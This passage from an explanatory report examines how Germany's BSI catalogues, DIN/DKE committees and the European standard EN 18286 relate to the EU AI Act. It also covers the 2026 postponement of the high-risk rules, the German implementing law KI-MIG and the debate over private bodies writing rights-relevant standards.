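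| Legal effect | None | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission cites it |

The BSI had criteria in use more than five years before the European draft was open for comment. Most of that lead comes from JTC 21 starting late, but the European work was also slow, since the draft was originally due for enquiry in August 2025. However, no BSI catalogue can give companies the legal advantage they now get from following the European standard on quality management for AI. The Commission cited that standard in the Official Journal in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

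### Do more criteria help?

One objection is that all this creates too much work for companies. If a firm sells a cloud-based credit scoring system to German banks, customers could ask for C5 and AIC4 reports, and a bank could want to apply the finance criteria. The firm's developers may be using QUAIDAL for the training data, and it will also have to consider the European standards on datasets and cybersecurity. Each document is voluntary, but a small supplier can hardly refuse if a large customer insists.

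The advisory firm KPMG presents AIC4 as a way for cloud providers to demonstrate security in line with the AI Act, which may add to the confusion. An AIC4 report can be useful evidence, but it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

Providers can avoid some of this duplication because C5 has rules for using evidence from other audits. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has matched the 243 control objectives in its AI Controls Matrix to AIC4 and to international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, according to TalEliyahu's *Awesome AI Security*, a list of security resources. A company can use a comparison like this to see which of its controls already meet another set of criteria. The Alliance's comparison is also one of the few visible signs that anyone outside Germany has taken up the BSI's work.

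The catalogues are easier to defend as a starting point for people who write standards. A committee can argue for months about what a good test of robustness would look like, and it should agree faster if somebody has already tried one. The BSI wanted AIC4 to contribute to international standards and European certification schemes.

This argument depends on the BSI finding out how well its criteria work, and it set up no reliable way to do so for AIC4. Auditors do not send it their reports, so it relies on whatever feedback companies choose to give. It may never learn that auditors interpret a criterion differently, or that a requirement is expensive and catches few problems. "Zertifizierte KI" is better designed in this respect because its partners test their methods on real systems and DIN takes part in discussing the results. The BSI could get much the same benefit from its catalogues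 by asking auditors for anonymised findings and sharing them with the joint committee.

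## How did Germany prepare its standards work for the EU AI Act?

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. These include AI for eight sensitive areas, such as hiring and lending, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, inform users, allow human oversight, and make their systems accurate, robust and secure (Articles 9 to 15). They also need a quality management system (Article 17) and a conformity assessment (Article 43). Most of these requirements are general. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure for hiring software. In its 2025 standardisation request, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to supply the detail.

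### What DIN and DKE wanted

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and DIN and DKE responded with a position paper in June. In a webinar three years later, DIN and DKE (2024) said the standards could be delayed because the Act was demanding and left room for interpretation, and because the experts' interests diverged so much that consensus was sometimes difficult. The remedies they listed included leaner procedures at CEN and CENELEC, political support from the Commission, and direct assessment of the drafts by Commission officials instead of outside consultants.

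They also wanted everybody to understand the drawbacks of "common specifications", which are technical rules the Commission may write if the standards bodies do not deliver the standards. DIN and DKE have an interest in this because such rules would bypass their committees. But German companies would also lose influence, because they can join a DIN committee but have no comparable seat inside the Commission.

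DIN presented the second edition of the roadmap as support for the Act. In an article, CEN-CENELEC names transparency, robustness and accuracy as requirements that European standards would have to specify, and credits the roadmap with identifying which standards were missing. The roadmap sorted the missing standards by working group, and several groups each dealt with a single sector. The Commission based its request on the articles of the Act and asked first for standards that apply to every sector. Much of the German work was therefore more specialised than what JTC 21 had to produce first.

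### EN 18286, from request to Official Journal

EN 18286 is the first standard that CEN and CENELEC completed for the AI Act. It covers how providers in all sectors set up, run and maintain a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The dates below come mainly from DIN, Digital Policy Alert and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*.

| Date | Step |
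|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for AI |
| 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and replaces its request with one based on the final Act |
| 30 October 2025 | The European enquiry opens, seven weeks late |
| 20 February to 20 April 2026 | DIN takes public comments on the German draft |
| 11 June 2026 | The approval vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
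| September 2026 | Date of the German edition, DIN EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The citation in the Official Journal takes effect |

A JTC 21 working group on "operational aspects" wrote the draft. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms in European standards work, provides the group's convenor. StandICT.eu's entry for the standard also lists a German expert, Christian Grafenauer, as a convenor. His role is weak evidence of German influence, since experts in European working groups serve in a personal capacity.

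In Germany, the joint committee's working group on foundational standards and conformity was responsible for the draft, and DIN (2026) gave the public two months to comment. A European enquiry normally lasts twelve weeks, so this one should have ended on 22 January 2026, four weeks before DIN published the German draft. Unless CEN and CENELEC extended the enquiry, anyone who waited for the German text commented after the first European vote. Those comments could have affected Germany's final vote, but probably not the text of the standard. DIN's entries for the draft and the finished standard include neither the German comments nor the German vote.

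### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

An international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed when JTC 21 was writing its own. DIN and DKE preferred to adopt international standards, but in their 2024 webinar they used ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of where adoption does not always work. The European Commission examined the standard and decided that it could not cover Article 17 of the Act. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said this was because the standard and the Act use "risk" in different senses and their management systems have different aims.

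Suppose a company in Munich sells software that ranks job applicants. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it starts from its own objectives. It might treat unfair rankings as a risk alongside losing customers or missing a delivery date, and decide how much risk to accept. The AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If the software pushes older applicants down the list, the company must deal with this even if its customers are satisfied and nobody has complained. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that "quality" in EN 18286 means compliance with regulation.

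In 2018 the German government wanted international AI standards so that companies could sell the same product everywhere. But a German exporter may now need ISO/IEC 42001 to satisfy customers abroad and EN 18286 to satisfy authorities at home.

### What a provider gains from the standard

As soon as EN 18286 was published in the summer of 2026, the Munich company could organise its procedures around it and show them to customers, but no authority had to presume that those procedures met the Act. Since 14 October, authorities have had to presume this for the requirements the standard covers.

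This helps with the quality management system, but the company still has to show separately that its training data are representative and its rankings are accurate, which will be harder while the other standards are missing. Small firms have another option, since the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act extend a simplified form of quality management from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized companies.

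The benefit is also mostly preparation, because the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A company that builds its quality management system now can be reasonably sure it will not have to rebuild it later. DIN sells the German version of the standard from €149.80 (DIN, 2026), which is cheap compared with the cost of following it.

### The late standards and the new deadlines

CEN and CENELEC had aimed to finish the AI Act standards by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. The cybersecurity standard is planned for publication in January 2027, after that target. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on logging, was once ahead of EN 18286. Its experts had reached consensus by the end of October 2025, but the European ballot was still a few weeks away, and EN 18286 overtook it. In February 2026, JTC 21 was still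 working on standards for risk management and conformity assessment. The standard on datasets was unfinished when DIN listed it as a project.

The Commission had foreseen some of the problems in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and structure, and how they fitted together. The last of these is hard for a single committee to fix because a provider needs the standards on risk, data and cybersecurity to work as a set, but different groups write them at different speeds.

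Late standards were one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the delay in national supervision as another. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), less than a week before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. The deadlines are now:

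- **2 December 2027** for high-risk systems in the eight listed areas, such as the applicant-ranking software. This is 16 months later than before, as Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes.
- **August 2028** for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The transparency rules, which include a requirement to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2026.

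### What the changes mean for industrial AI

Several of the amendments should help manufacturers, who matter more to Germany than to most EU countries. The regulation narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that only makes a machine more efficient or checks products for cosmetic faults does not count as one merely because it is part of a regulated product. Where product law already protects people equally well, the Commission may limit the matching requirements of the AI Act. The regulation also amends the EU's machinery law.

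The regulation does not record which country asked for what, so these changes do not show what the federal government argued in the negotiations. They are also separate from the position of DIN and DKE, whose documented concern in 2024 was to keep the technical work in the standards bodies and finish it in time.

The clearest opportunity for German standards work is in future standards. The regulation instructs the Commission to request documents that combine the AI Act standards with those for particular products, so that manufacturers do not have to test and document the same thing twice. The second roadmap collected needs of this kind for medicine, mobility and industrial automation. These needs were collected too early for the first round of European standards but could be useful for the combined documents.

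### The KI-MIG

Germany contributed to the delay in national supervision. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the federal cabinet adopted its bill only on 11 February 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Bundestag passed the law, the KI-MIG, on 11 June, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, consented on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). The law entered into force on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline.

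The law gives the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates the telecommunications and energy networks. According to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), it is now the market surveillance authority for the AI Act, the single point of contact, and the place where people can complain. Some other authorities keep their own responsibilities. The Bundestag added a committee of federal and state authorities to coordinate them, as described in the Bundestag's *Drucksache 375/26*.

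The BSI is involved mainly through cybersecurity. The new committee also includes the authority that supervises the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and the BSI is taking on that role in Germany. Under EU law, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers them. Because the BSI will be supervising binding rules, it could have more influence over AI security than it has through its voluntary catalogues.

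The KI-MIG did not have to give standards legal force, because the AI Act already does so for the whole EU. The Bundesnetzagentur must apply the presumption of conformity like any other authority. Its page *AI standardisation* describes the DIN/DKE joint committee as having a particular role in standards work. In a resolution adopted with the law, the Bundestag welcomed the law's aim of an innovation-friendly framework with little bureaucracy. Usable standards would serve this aim, since a company with clear standards to follow has less need to ask the authority what the law means.

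### Should private committees settle questions of rights?

The main criticism of this system is that it lets private bodies make political decisions. Most product standards deal with matters such as the strength of a cable, but a standard for the AI Act may have to specify how a provider checks whether hiring software disadvantages women. A weak test would allow discriminatory software to be presumed legal. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory took this complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. Its researcher Bram Vranken, quoted in *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, called the Commission's decision to delegate such policy to a private body "deeply problematic".

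Corporate Europe Observatory also argues that a few large companies dominate the work. The evidence on this is poor. The Commission cites a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But the Commission holds no official statistics, and the membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. "Independents" is also a vague category, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients. Even a reliable headcount would not settle the question, because an expert whose employer pays for every meeting can do more than one who attends occasionally.

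The Commission's defence is partly practical. It argues that companies have the technical knowledge needed to write these standards and are their main users, and that providers of AI systems could not take part at all under the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups. This is a good argument for including industry, but it does not explain why the public should not know who the experts work for.

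Consumers and trade unions are also represented in JTC 21. ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, has experts in all of the committee's working groups, and the ETUC, the European trade union confederation, leads its task group on inclusiveness. EU funding for all their standards work, including AI, averages €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the ETUC. Neither organisation can vote, because only national bodies do. Consumers and unions therefore also need influence in national committees such as the German one, where the consensus rule gives weight to substantiated objections. Finding people to do this takes effort, and in June 2023 DIN's consumer council, the DIN-Verbraucherrat (2023), was looking for people to join its group of AI experts.

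The Commission's review is a stronger safeguard. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and the Commission checks every finished standard before citing it. Its checklist covers whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce the tests. The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that the Commission is willing to use this power. However, it may not rewrite a standard's technical content. It can refuse to cite the standard or consider writing common specifications, but either would take time that providers may not have.

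After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can file a formal objection if the standard does not fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The federal government can therefore challenge a European standard in a way that it cannot inside DIN.

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the standards in substance before approving them, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), but she suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. In an earlier letter, the Ombudsman had pointed out that harmonised standards are part of EU law. The EU's Court of Justice has recognised an overriding public interest in access to the finished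 texts, but has not decided whether this extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission says it must refuse access to such documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The critics are more convincing on this point, because people should be able to find out who wrote a text that will shape how the law protects them, and what the alternatives were.

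### The TÜV association and independent testing

Outside testing can also guard against weak standards, because an inspector may notice a problem that the provider has missed or would rather ignore. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, welcomed the decision to concentrate supervision in the Bundesnetzagentur. In a release carried by Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), it called for the authorities to set up market surveillance and notification quickly. Notification is how a state authorises outside bodies to carry out conformity assessments.

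The association's members sell such assessments, so they gain from rules that require them. The 2026 amendments limit this market. If product law lets a manufacturer choose a procedure based on harmonised standards, that option remains available when the product contains high-risk AI, and the manufacturer does not automatically need an outside inspection. More complete standards could therefore mean fewer customers for the TÜV companies.

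Their request for speed is still reasonable. Bodies already authorised under certain product laws may, under some conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This period ends in January 2028, about half a year before the rules for AI in products apply. Inspection companies will need authorisation under the AI Act by then, or manufacturers who want or need an outside assessment could have trouble getting one.
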